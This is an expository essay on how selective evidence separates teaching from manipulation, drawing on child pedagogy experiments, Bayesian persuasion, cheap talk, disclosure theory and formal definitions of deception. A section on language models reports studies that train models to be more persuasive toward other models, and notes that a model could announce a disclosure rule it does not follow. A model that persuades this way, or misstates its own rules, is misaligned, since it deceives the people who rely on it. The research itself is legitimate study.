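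A learner who trusts an incomplete lesson may also stop looking for what is missing. In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy that could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed image of the child's face. With one group, the experimenter said "This is how my toy works!" and demonstrated the squeak twice. She gave a second group the same lesson but then said she had to go and write something down. With a third group she seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and with a fourth she demonstrated nothing. She then invited every child to play and figure out how the toy worked.

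| What the experimenter did | Other functions found, out of 3 | Kinds of action tried | Playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 0.72 | 4.00 | 119 s |
| Taught the squeak, then broke off | 1.30 | 5.30 | 180 s |
| Squeaked the toy by accident | 1.20 | 5.90 | 133 s |
| Demonstrated nothing | 1.15 | 6.15 | 206 s |

On all three measures, the children who got the full lesson explored less than the other groups combined (p < .05). The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison because those children heard the same words and saw the same demonstration, but had a reason to think the experimenter might have gone on to show more. The experimenter was in the same position as the salesman, and Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that her demonstration was deceptive. A child who believes the toy only squeaks is also less likely to press the button that would show it does more.

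A teacher's omission can also mislead bystanders. In a second experiment with 64 preschoolers, children taught directly found an average of 0.50 other functions of the toy, and those who overheard the lesson given to another child found 0.75. Children who overheard it given to an adult found 1.31, and those who overheard the experimenter squeaking the toy for her own pleasure found 1.00. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that children treat a lesson for another child as suited to themselves because the other child probably knows as little as they do, whereas an adult may need to be told different things. The children may also have paid less attention to a lesson for an adult, although they learned the squeak equally well.

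Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues, in *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, found the same restriction in 77 American two-year-olds. But teaching need not restrict exploration. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* distinguishes demonstrating how something works from teaching by encouraging a child to explore.

Six- and seven-year-olds rate a teacher lower for leaving out information. In *Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014), children first found out for themselves whether a toy had one function or four. They then watched a puppet teach another learner about the toy by demonstrating a single function. Children who knew the toy had three more functions rated the puppet lower than children who knew it had only one.

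In a second experiment with six-year-olds, the teacher then demonstrated one of a new toy's four functions. MIT News reported that children who had earlier seen the teacher leave things out explored the new toy much more thoroughly than those who had earlier seen a complete demonstration. Both groups had the same lesson about the new toy, so the difference came from what they had learned about the teacher.

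The suspicion formula predicts the direction of this effect. Suppose a child is 90% sure that a teacher is helpful, then discovers that the teacher left B out of a lesson. A hider is four times as likely as a helper to do this, so the child's trust falls to 0.9 × 0.25 / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1), or 69%. When the teacher shows one function of the next toy, the child puts the probability of a second function at 32% instead of 25%. One omission changes her estimate only slightly, and she could discover it only because she had explored the first toy herself.

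Younger children have more trouble recognising an incomplete lesson. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba (2018) asked children to rate one teacher who showed every function and another who left some out. The 28 six- and seven-year-olds told the two apart in either order, but the 82 four- and five-year-olds did so only if they saw the complete lesson first. The preschoolers who stop exploring after a lesson may therefore be the least able to recognise an incomplete one.

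Adults also consider why a teacher left something out. Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues, in *Not by number alone*, showed 1,024 people cartoons in which a character discovers some or all of a gadget's four functions and then teaches some of them. People rated his teaching higher when he taught more functions and more useful ones, and lower when he had known about more functions than he taught. They could allow for his ignorance because the cartoon had shown them what he knew. A real learner usually has to guess what the teacher knows, and it ends up with the same beliefs about the gadget whether the teacher withheld a function or didn't know about it.

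### Real studies, false conclusions

A sender may select evidence from other people's honest research. In 1954 a committee set up by American tobacco companies sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. It emphasised studies that suited the industry and questioned the rest. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a model to test whether such selective sharing alone could change beliefs.

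In the model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better, but they don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with a random degree of belief in the new treatment. Those who favour it test it on patients every round, share the results with their neighbours in a network, and update by Bayes' theorem. Policy makers run no tests, start out sceptical of the new treatment, and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results and shows every policy maker only those that favour the old treatment.

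For example, suppose a new treatment works 60% of the time, and everyone knows that its success rate is either 60% or 40%. Each success then multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. A typical study of ten patients has six successes and four failures, a surplus of two successes. But about one study in six has more failures than successes by chance. If ten scientists run one study each per round, these studies together contain an average surplus of 4.7 failures per round.

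A policy maker who listens to one scientist therefore receives about two net successes per round from the scientist and 4.7 net failures from the propagandist. The odds in favour of the better treatment fall to about a third of their previous value each round. To outweigh the propagandist, the policy maker needs to listen to at least three scientists, who together provide about six net successes per round.

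Weatherall and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with 4 to 50 scientists. In many of them, the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. Without a propagandist, policy makers lagged only slightly behind the scientists. Policy makers who listened to a larger share of the scientists were harder to deceive.

Deception is somewhat easier in the model because policy makers count a result twice if it reaches them from both a scientist and the propagandist. Without this double counting, listening to two scientists is just enough in the worked example. A more important assumption is that policy makers treat the propagandist's studies as an ordinary sample. Weatherall and colleagues describe them as updating rationally on all the evidence they have, but in this respect they are naive learners. If they knew that there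 had been ten studies and that the propagandist passed on every unfavourable one, they could infer from receiving two that the other eight were neutral or favourable.

These simulations can't establish how much the tobacco campaign delayed regulation. Weatherall and colleagues claim only that the mechanism is realistic enough to have worked, and point to historical evidence that the industry used it. They also considered a propagandist who pays for new studies and publishes only the favourable ones. This worked too, but often less well than sharing other people's results, which costs less and doesn't interfere with the research. They conclude that fraud is unnecessary, riskier and often less effective. Journalists who report both sides in order to be fair can unintentionally have a similar effect.

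### Why a ban on false statements does not prevent this

A rule against false statements applies to each statement separately, so it permits the salesman's demonstration, the pirate's treasure spots and each of the propagandist's studies. Each sender misleads the learner by how he selects examples, and he never has to state his selection rule. An inspector who watched only the demonstration could not distinguish the salesman from an honest teacher whose toy has one function. She would also have to know that the salesman knew about function B and could have shown it.

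Learners normally fill this gap with an assumption. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* notes that several theories of communication agree that listeners routinely assume speakers are giving them enough information. A ban on lying can make the problem worse if it encourages that assumption. The ban guarantees that A works, but doesn't affect whether the sender would have shown B. A customer who thinks there is a 50% chance the salesman is being helpful puts the chance of two functions at 38% after his demonstration. If the ban persuades her to trust him completely, that figure drops to 20%.

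Senders can show everything only when the subject is very small, so requiring them to do so is not a practical way to stop the salesman. A teacher with time for three even numbers has to leave out the rest, and "2, 18, 202" is a good lesson because of how she chose them. A workable rule would have to allow her selection and forbid the salesman's, although both consist entirely of true examples.

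## Teaching and persuading as choices of what to reveal

The salesman's customer draws the wrong conclusion because she has to guess his selection rule. Suppose he had to publish the rule before he saw the toy, and could not break it. She would then know exactly what to infer when he left out a function, so he could no longer fool her by doing so. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that senders in this position can often still persuade people to act as the senders want.

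### The prosecutor and the judge

Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants a just verdict, so she convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but by law he must report the full result.

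If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. He does better with an investigation that comes back "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for a share x of the innocent ones. After a "guilty" result, the judge's belief in guilt is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

which is at least 1/2 as long as x is no more than 3/7. The prosecutor therefore chooses 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the result is "guilty" for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

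She is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, or 70% of the time. She would have done equally well by acquitting everyone without looking at the evidence, whereas full disclosure would have made her right every time. The investigation gives her information, since it clears 40 people for certain, but she would have acquitted them anyway. After a "guilty" result, guilt and innocence are equally likely, so convicting is no more accurate on average than acquitting.

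The 40 acquittals make the "guilty" results believable. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that a car salesman might likewise tell some buyers that a car is not for them, so that the rest trust him enough to buy.

A judge with a little evidence of her own can do better. Suppose she will also hear an independent witness who points to the right verdict 60% of the time. If the prosecutor kept x at 3/7, she would follow the witness and convict only half of the 60. His best response is to lower x to 2/7, so that 50 results are "guilty" and each leaves her 60% sure of guilt. Testimony that points to innocence then lowers her belief only to 50%, and she still convicts. The testimony therefore never changes her verdict, but the prosecutor's response to it reduces wrongful convictions from 30 to 20.

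### Beliefs that average to the prior

Under the prosecutor's best rule, the judge's belief in guilt is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, so it averages 0.3, which is her prior. The average belief equals the prior under every selection rule, provided the receiver knows the rule and applies Bayes' theorem. The prosecutor therefore can't make the judge think worse of defendants on average. The toy salesman who always hides function B shifts a trusting customer's average belief, but only because she is wrong about his rule.

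Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that correct updating imposes no other limit. Every set of posteriors that averages to the prior has a rule that produces it. A sender can therefore choose the beliefs he wants and then work out the investigation that produces them. The probability of a result in a given state is the desired belief in that state after the result, multiplied by how often the result should occur and divided by the state's prior. For an innocent defendant and a "guilty" result, this is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or 3/7.

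The sender can choose those beliefs by concavification, which uses a graph of his expected payoff v against the receiver's belief μ. For the prosecutor, the graph is flat at 0 until μ reaches 0.5, where it jumps to 1. If a rule splits the prior into two beliefs, the sender's average payoff is the height of the straight line between the two matching points on the graph, measured at the prior. The best he can achieve is the height at the prior of the concave closure V, the curve formed by stretching a string tightly over the graph. For the prosecutor, V(μ) = 2μ up to 0.5 and 1 after that, so V(0.3) = 0.6. If 10% of defendants were guilty, he could get convictions in 20% of cases. If more than half were guilty, he would do best to investigate nothing.

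Partial disclosure can also serve the public. The survey *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) describes a model of speeding that Lazear published in 2006. Suppose 20 police officers patrol a 100-mile road, one mile each, and drivers slow down wherever the chance of meeting an officer is at least 40%. If the officers pick their miles at random, the chance is 20% everywhere and nobody slows down. If they always patrol the same 20 miles, drivers learn which ones and slow down only there. If the police announce that they will patrol a particular 50-mile stretch and pick miles at random within it, drivers slow down on all 50 miles because the chance there is 40%.

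### When both want the same thing

The prosecutor becomes a teacher if he shares the judge's goal of reaching the right verdict. At belief μ, her best verdict is right with probability μ or 1 − μ, whichever is larger, so the graph of his payoff is a V with its lowest point at μ = 1/2. A string stretched over the V runs straight between its two ends, at a payoff of 1. He can reach that payoff only if the judge always ends up certain, so full disclosure is his best rule.

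The same argument works for other decisions. The expected payoff from any fixed action is a straight line in the receiver's belief, and choosing the best action at each belief gives a curve that never bends downwards. A sender who shares the receiver's goal therefore never gains by withholding information. The teachers in Bayesian pedagogy also want the learner to know the truth, but they can show only a few examples, so they have to select. Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender has no such limit, so he withholds information only when his goals and the receiver's differ.

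A lobbyist and a politician who partly agree illustrate the cases in between. The politician wants a policy equal to ω, the best one for society, which lies between 0 and 1. The lobbyist wants

αω + (1 − α)ω*

where ω* is a fixed target above 1 and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much he cares about ω. Each loses the squared distance between the actual policy and the one they want. The lobbyist's best choice is full disclosure if α is above 1/2 and no disclosure if it is below. At exactly 1/2, it makes no difference.

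The politician sets the policy equal to her estimate of ω. If ω rises by 0.1, the lobbyist wants the policy to rise by 0.1α. Full disclosure makes it rise by 0.1, and no disclosure leaves it unchanged, so he picks whichever is closer to what he wants. The politician's estimates must average to her prior estimate, so he can't move the average policy towards his target ω*. The target therefore doesn't affect his choice, however extreme it is.

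In this example, the lobbyist commissions either a fully revealing study or none. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that real industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. They suggest this may be because the intended audience is not fully rational, lobbyists can distort the results afterwards, or the real payoffs differ from those in the example.

Closer agreement does not always give the receiver more information, either. Suppose the judge becomes more like the prosecutor and convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least 40% likely. The prosecutor can now get "guilty" results for 75 defendants, 45 of them innocent. The judge learns less than before because he needs less evidence to persuade her.

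### Senders who cannot commit

The prosecutor's plan works only because he can't depart from it. If he could, he would report "guilty" for every innocent defendant instead of three in seven. Every defendant would then be reported guilty, so the judge would still put the chance of guilt at 30% and acquit.

Some real senders are bound in this way. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Schools publish their grading policies, and medical researchers register trials before enrolling patients. Kamenica adds that a sender who deals with many receivers, one after another, may keep to a rule to protect their reputation.

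Other models assume that the sender learns the truth and then decides what to reveal. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theory of direct communication into two approaches. In verifiable disclosure, which Grossman and Milgrom introduced in 1981, the sender can withhold information but can't lie. In cheap talk, he can claim anything without penalty. The table compares both with persuasion and with Bayesian pedagogy. The prosecutor in the first row wants just verdicts, as a teacher would, while those in the other rows want convictions. The prosecutor in the last row can prove guilt whenever the defendant is guilty.

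| Model | Does the sender commit in advance? | What has to be true? | What does the receiver know? | Convictions per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian pedagogy | No | The evidence | The sender wants to help | 30 |
| Bayesian persuasion | Yes, to a public rule | The reported result | The sender's goal and rule | 60 |
| Cheap talk | No | Nothing | The sender's goal | 0 |
| Verifiable disclosure | No | Whatever the sender reveals | The sender's goal, and that he could prove guilt | 30 |

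The judge is right every time under pedagogy and disclosure, but only 70% of the time under persuasion and cheap talk. Compared with cheap talk, being able to commit gains the prosecutor 60 convictions but doesn't benefit the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would give a sender more than persuasion does.

Cheap talk fails completely in the courtroom because the prosecutor always wants the same verdict. It can work when what the sender wants depends partly on the truth. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that, in this case, a sender who knows a number effectively reports only which of several intervals it lies in.

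For example, suppose an engineer knows what a bridge repair will cost, while the council knows only that every amount up to $1 million is equally likely. The council wants to pay the exact cost, the engineer wants it to pay $100,000 more, and each side's loss is the square of the difference between the payment and the amount it wants. The council can't trust an exact figure, because if it did, the engineer would add $100,000. But he can credibly say whether the cost is above or below $300,000. The council pays $150,000 if he says "below" and $650,000 if he says "above". If the cost is exactly $300,000, he has no preference between the two answers, because the $400,000 he wants is halfway between the two payments. He prefers to say "below" at any lower cost and "above" at any higher cost.

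He can't credibly use more than two intervals, but if he wanted only $50,000 extra, he could use three. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that receivers do better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided both sides settle on the scheme with the most intervals. They might not, because it is also stable for the engineer to talk nonsense and the council to ignore him.

Both sides would be better off if the engineer could commit to a rule, because he would promise to reveal the exact cost. The council pays $500,000 on average whatever rule he chooses, so vagueness can't raise his average payment and only adds errors that he dislikes. Whether a receiver benefits from a sender's commitment therefore depends on what they disagree about.

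### Why silence should give a sender away

A sender who can prove the truth may be unable to keep it secret. Suppose restaurants have hygiene scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each can choose whether to post its score on the door.

1. If diners assume that a restaurant with no posted score is average, they expect a 3, so restaurants with a 4 or 5 post theirs.
2. The others now average 2, so those with a 3 post theirs too.
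3. The remaining average is 1.5, so those with a 2 post theirs.

Only restaurants that scored a 1 still have no score on the door, so diners can infer the score from its absence. Economists call this unravelling. It doesn't happen with the toy salesman because demonstrating A can't prove that there is no B.

Unravelling can partly replace commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor could conceal his results without changing the outcome, as long as the judge knew what investigation he had run and could verify anything he revealed. If he said nothing about a test she knew he had ordered, she could guess the result.

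Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, although the theory predicts that they would disclose nearly everything. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average.

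In the restaurant example, suppose diners treat a missing score as a 2.5. Restaurants with a 1 or a 2 then do better to post nothing. Their average score is 1.5, so diners overestimate them by one point on average. Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion among people who did not get repeated feedback. Diners who later saw the inspection reports might learn to assume that a missing score is the lowest one.

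### Changing the prior or the story

So far the sender has influenced the receiver only through evidence. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, add framing, a message that changes the receiver's prior but doesn't depend on the truth. In their example, a clothing brand uses one slogan for a whole range of products, which gives no information about any particular jacket but affects what shoppers expect. The brand also offers discounts that vary with the product's quality, which shoppers interpret using Bayes' theorem. The model treats framing as a change in beliefs rather than wishes. In support, Dütting and colleagues cite an experiment in which people played the same game differently depending on whether it was called the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game".

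Framing can leave the judge worse off than if she had ignored the prosecutor. Suppose an opening speech raises her prior that a defendant is guilty from 30% to 40%, although the true rate is still 30%. The prosecutor can now get "guilty" results for two thirds of the innocent, and she convicts 77 defendants out of 100. She is right only 53% of the time, but would have been right 70% of the time if she had acquitted everyone. A judge who had the correct prior and knew the prosecutor's rule would do at least as well, on average, as if she ignored him. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore suggest that if persuasion systematically harms receivers, the receivers may not be fully rational.

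Framing is risky for a sender who can't adjust his evidence to it. If the prosecutor has fixed x at 3/7 and the judge's prior turns out to be 29%, a "guilty" result leaves her belief in guilt just below 50%, and his conviction rate drops from 60% to zero. If he can change x to suit her prior, he loses only about one conviction per 100 defendants. Dütting and colleagues prove more generally that a tiny error about the receiver's prior can greatly reduce the sender's payoff when the rule is fixed, but that small errors do little damage when the sender chooses the framing and the rule together. With a fixed rule, even finding a nearly optimal framing is NP-hard. In a case study on advertising, they used language models to predict what shoppers would believe after reading a slogan and to search for better slogans. They describe their tests of how well the models predict beliefs as preliminary.

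A persuader can also supply an interpretation of the evidence without changing the evidence or the prior. In a model by the economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam, the receiver already knows all the data and adopts the persuader's explanation if it fits the data better than her own.

Suppose a fund manager lost money for three years and then made money for two. An investor assumes that the manager has a fixed chance of success each year, and at first considers every value equally likely. Under this assumption, the record has a probability of 1/60, and the chance of success next year is 3/7, or 43%. The manager then says that he changed his strategy after the third year, which gave him a new chance of success. If so, the record has a probability of 1/12, and the chance of success next year is 3/4. The investor adopts his explanation because it makes the record five times as probable.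 She is a naive learner about the choice of explanation, because she doesn't allow for the manager having picked the date of the change after seeing the results. Showing her more of the record wouldn't help, since she has already seen all of it.

### Language models as senders and receivers

Language models can play these games in ordinary prose, which makes it harder to state the sender's rule and to hold the sender to it. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had models play a professor writing recommendation letters to an employer, a prosecutor addressing a judge, and police dealing with drivers. Without retraining the models, they used an algorithm to search for better instructions for each side in response to the other's, adjusting, for instance, how much detail the professor gives about a student. They report that the method reproduced the theory's results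 in the classic games and found effective strategies in more complex ones. The experimenters met the commitment condition themselves by describing the sender's rule to the receiver. The courtroom game is a standard textbook example, so its solution may have been in the models' training data.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, measured how far one model, the sender, could move another's support for a claim on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1, the most persuasive of the seven senders, raised a small Llama model's support by 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. GPT-4o raised it by 0.06 and 0.62 points. Training a much smaller sender with reinforcement learning that rewarded successful persuasion increased its three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The training also made it more persuasive with a Mistral model that was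 not used in its training.

These gains depend on the receiver as much as on the sender. With one message, DeepSeek-R1 moved the Mistral model by 1.48 points, over six times as far as it moved the Llama model. Even the small sender moved Mistral by 1.21 points before any training.

The theory also limits how large the gains could be with an ideal receiver. If a receiver has the right prior and picks the point on the scale closest to its average estimate, the sender can't shift that estimate on average, and rounding can't add a full point. An average gain of 1.27 points is therefore too large for such a receiver. Either the receivers started out too sceptical of these claims, or they changed their minds more than the arguments justified. Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama model, and conclude that the receiver's changes of mind were mostly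 reasonable in direction and size. This favours the first explanation, though the same arguments may have swayed the reviewers.

In Cheng and You's experiment, the sender knows the truth before it writes, and the receiver never sees a rule linking the truth to the message. The experiment is therefore closer to cheap talk than to Bayesian persuasion, despite the theory behind it.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, tried to solve this by having the sender state its rule during the conversation. A car seller might say that, if the car is bad, the buyer should assume an 80% chance that he will lie and call it good. If half of all cars are good, a buyer who believes this and hears "it's good" should put the probability that the car is good at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 56%.

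He and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary persuasion in 100 scenarios. When they gave DeepSeek-V3.1 the relevant probabilities and payoffs, it won acceptance 98% of the time with explicit calculations and 83% of the time with the same argument in everyday language, compared with 58% for a simple appeal and 56% for a more rhetorical one. The advantage shrank when the model had to work out the numbers itself. Acceptance was then 87% with explicit calculations, 96% with everyday language, 84% for the simple appeal and 86% for the rhetorical one.

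However, nothing forces the sender to follow the rule it announces, so the announcement is cheap talk. The prosecutor could tell the judge that he reports "guilty" for only three in seven innocent defendants and then report it for all of them. If she believed him, she would convict all 100 defendants, of whom only 30 are guilty. He et al. count acceptance as success, so their measure does not distinguish a receiver who correctly weighed an honest rule from one who trusted a false one.

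## Telling teaching from manipulation by what the learner ends up believing

You could tell teaching from manipulation by checking whether the lesson improved the learner's beliefs. Counting acceptances only measures whether the sender got what it wanted. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to check for improvement, and the same lesson can pass one test and fail another.

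### Whether the target is true

The simplest test is whether the hypothesis the sender wants the learner to believe is true. The toy salesman fails because he wants the customer to believe that a two-function toy has one function. The teacher who shows 2, 18 and 202 to convey "even numbers" passes because that is the correct concept. An inspector who knows the truth and the hypothesis the sender intends can apply this test without knowing anything about how the learner thinks.

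The test resembles philosophy's traditional definition of deception, intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, consider that definition too narrow, because a message may shift someone's probabilities without causing a false belief. A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand only has to make an opponent doubtful enough to fold, not convince him that the hand is strong. The salesman's naive customer ends up two-thirds sure that the toy has one function, which may or may not count as believing it.

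A sender can also reach a true target by dubious means, like the teacher who used a false data point to give ridge regression the right slope. Defenders of the truth test can reply that the learner's result was still correct, so any objection must be to the method.

### Whether the truth becomes more probable

To allow for degrees of belief, you can score a message m by how much it changes the logarithm of the learner's probability for the true hypothesis h:

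score = ln P(h | m) − ln P(h)

A positive score means the learner has moved towards the truth. If the toy has two functions and the salesman shows only A, the naive learner's score is ln(1/3) − ln(1/2) = −0.41. The table compares this score with those of other learners, and with scores for an honest demonstration of a toy that has one function.

| Learner | Two functions, sees only A | One function, sees A |
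|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.41 | +0.29 |
| Trusting, after one round of reasoning | −0.92 | +0.47 |
| Fully suspicious | 0 | 0 |

Fallis and Lewis call a message misleading if it makes the learner's probabilities less accurate, but leave open how to measure accuracy. The choice of measure can affect whether a message counts as misleading when there are three hypotheses, but not when there are two. Suppose a learner gives each of three hypotheses 1/3, and a message changes this to 35% for the truth, 65% for one falsehood and 0% for the other. The learner has become slightly more accurate by the logarithmic score, but less accurate by the Brier rule, which adds up the squared errors for all the hypotheses.

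Requiring a positive score every time would be too strict, because honest evidence can mislead by chance. In an example from *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014), Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that a die is fair and a 10% chance that it lands on five one time in five. If the die is fair and she throws a five, her belief that it is fair drops to 88%. Any other number raises it to just over 90%, and her belief after one throw of a fair die averages very slightly above 90%. Francetich and Kreps prove that the expected posterior for the truth is never below the prior, whatever the truth is, and in the journal version they prove that the expected log posterior is never below the log prior.

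Averaging over everything a sender might show also separates the salesman from a demonstrator who flips a coin. With a two-function toy, the coin-flipper leaves the naive learner's belief at 1/3 half the time and at 1 the other half, for an average of 2/3. The salesman always shows A alone, so the learner's average belief is 1/3, which is below her prior. But the theorem assumes that the learner knows how probable each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis. Any sender whose selection rule the learner knows will therefore pass this test, including the prosecutor who gets 30 innocent people convicted.

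The prosecutor would fail if each message had to pass separately, but so would some cooperative senders. *Deception as Cooperation*, by Martínez, gives an example in which a sender knows which of three equally likely states holds, and a receiver has to pick one of three actions. Their interests partly conflict, and a fair-minded designer gives them a signalling scheme halfway between the best one for each. The receiver averages 9.3 points out of 10, compared with 6.7 without any communication. Yet one of the messages leaves the receiver believing that the first state has a probability of 70% and the second 30%. When the second state holds, this message lowers the probability of the truth from 33% to 30%, and it counts as misleading by all three measures of accuracy that Martínez tries. He concludes that we can't tell whether a single message is manipulative without considering the whole scheme.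 However, a designer would need to enforce the scheme, because the sender could gain by departing from it.

A learner can also become more accurate and still be exploited. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Suppose a *Photinus* male initially assigns a 90% probability to no female being nearby, 8% to a mate and 2% to a predator. If a mate and a predator are equally likely to send the signal when present, seeing it changes these probabilities to 0%, 80% and 20%. If a predator sent it, the male now assigns ten times as much probability to the truth, but he flies to her and is eaten.

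The philosopher Brian Skyrms regards this as deception. By his definition, a signal is misleading if it raises the probability of any false state, and the firefly's signal makes a mate seem more likely. Fallis and Lewis object that, by the same definition, someone looking for a ball under three cups would be misled by finding the first cup empty, since that makes both of the others more likely and one of them is also empty. They accept that the firefly's signal was misleading when the mimicry first evolved, but not once males' responses have adjusted to how often predators send it. Defenders of the accuracy test call such cases "keeping someone in the dark", which can be sneaky without being deceptive.

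### Whether all the data would have led to the same belief

A male who knew everything that the predator knew would have stayed away. This suggests comparing the learner's final belief with what it would have believed on fuller evidence, instead of with its prior. Çelikok, Murena and Kaski (2020), in *Teaching to Learn*, define the manipulation level of a lesson as

Manip(z, D, θ) = d(Alg_z(D), θ)

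D is the whole dataset, and θ is the model the learner arrives at with the teacher. The learner's inner state, z, consists of its algorithm and its preferences among models, so Alg_z(D) is the model it would choose on its own if it had all the data. The function d measures the distance between θ and Alg_z(D). If the distance is zero, Çelikok and colleagues call the learner "enlightened" towards θ.

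An inspector can apply this test without knowing the truth. In the model of the tobacco campaign, every study the propagandist shared was real, but policy makers who saw all the studies would have reached a different conclusion from those who saw only his selection. The difference between the two conclusions measures the effect of his selection, whichever treatment is better.

Çelikok and colleagues' main example is software that helps someone build a linear model by suggesting variables to include. Some of the variables are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together, as a house's floor area and number of rooms tend to do. If a model of house prices includes both, their effects are hard to separate, and the estimate for each becomes unreliable. A user who doesn't know this will include every variable that correlates with the price. The software can prevent the mistake by never suggesting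 a second variable from a collinear group. The user then builds a good model, but only because the software hid variables he would have misused.

The simulated version has 10 independent variables and 15 collinear ones. The best model uses all 10 independent variables and only one of the collinear ones. A user who accepts every variable he sees would end up with 14 too many, so if the distance is the number of wrong choices, leading him to the best model has a manipulation level of 14.

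Çelikok and colleagues argue that a teacher who can't change how such a learner chooses models must either manipulate it or settle for less. Given all the data, the learner would pick something other than the best model. If the teacher gets it to the best model anyway, the result differs from what the learner would have chosen alone, which is manipulation by their definition. If the teacher avoids any such difference, the learner ends up with its own, worse model. (As printed, their first proposition measures manipulation towards the best model even when the learner has chosen another, which makes the first alternative true by definition. The argument here uses the model that the learner actually chose.)

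Software that suggests all 25 variables and lets the user include them all therefore gets a perfect manipulation level of zero, so the all-data test is a poor guide to whether a teacher has helped. Its defenders can reply that it measures how far the conclusion is the learner's own. The user with the good model could not explain to a colleague why it leaves out 14 variables that all correlate with the price, and might add them if the colleague asked.

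### Whether the learner could do it again alone

The software could also explain collinearity. In the simulations, each explanation has a 50% chance of turning a naive user into one who avoids collinear variables, so five explanations succeed 97% of the time. Çelikok and colleagues prove that a teacher who can observe the learner's inner state, and has some probability p of making it enlightened, has a policy that leads to the best model without manipulation with probability p. To make this worth the teacher's while, they give it the cost

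u₁ d(θ_T, θ*) + u₂ Σ d(Alg_z(D′), θ*(D′))

The first term is the error in the learner's model at the end of the lesson. The second adds up the errors the learner would later make alone on other datasets, D′. The weights u₁ and u₂ set how much each term matters.

When only the current dataset counted, the policy with the lowest penalty was to hide the extra variables and explain nothing, because an explanation carried a larger penalty than a suggestion. The researchers' own planning method, which only approximates the best policy, still gave some explanations and so had a higher penalty than a teacher that never explained. When the current dataset and the learner's future work had equal weight, the teacher that explained collinearity had the lowest total penalty. On ten new datasets without a teacher, users who understood collinearity made an average of 2.18 errors, while naive users made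 12.34. This large gap is unsurprising, because the researchers programmed one kind of user to avoid collinear variables and the other to ignore the problem. It is more informative that explaining had a lower penalty than hiding once the teacher's objective included the learner's future. In a second simulation, the teacher explained nothing but chose practice problems that brought a neural network to a starting point from which it learned new problems quickly. The network reached that point faster than it did with random practice.

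The independence test uses the learner's method after the lesson, so a teacher can pass by changing that method to produce the desired conclusion. A sect might train its members to discount every outside critic, until they could read all the evidence and still arrive at its doctrine on their own. Testing the members on new datasets would reveal this only if someone outside the sect supplied the right answers. Çelikok and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: a teacher could partly educate a learner, then choose as its target whatever the learner would then conclude anyway. Using the learner's original method would prevent this, but explaining collinearity would then count as manipulation, because the user's old method would have led to a different model.

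People also depend on others for much of their ordinary knowledge. A patient who hears the result of her blood test can't repeat the lab work, but that doesn't mean the doctor manipulated her. Defenders of the independence test could limit it to teachers who claim to pass on a skill, or who gain if the learner keeps needing them.

### Whether the learner decides better

The patient mainly wants to choose the right treatment, and a doctor can help with that without making her a chemist. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, gives separate definitions for what a message means, how it affects beliefs and how it affects decisions:

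- A message is a lie if the sender believes that its accepted meaning is false.
- A message m is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message, n, that would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. Formally, the beliefs after m are a mixture, p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ, where μ(· | n) are the beliefs after n, ρ gives the truth no probability and p is less than 1.
- A message is damaging if another message would have led the receiver to an action that is better for the receiver in the true state, so that U(θ, y(m)) < U(θ, y(n)). Here θ is the true state, y(m) is the receiver's action after m, and U is the receiver's payoff.

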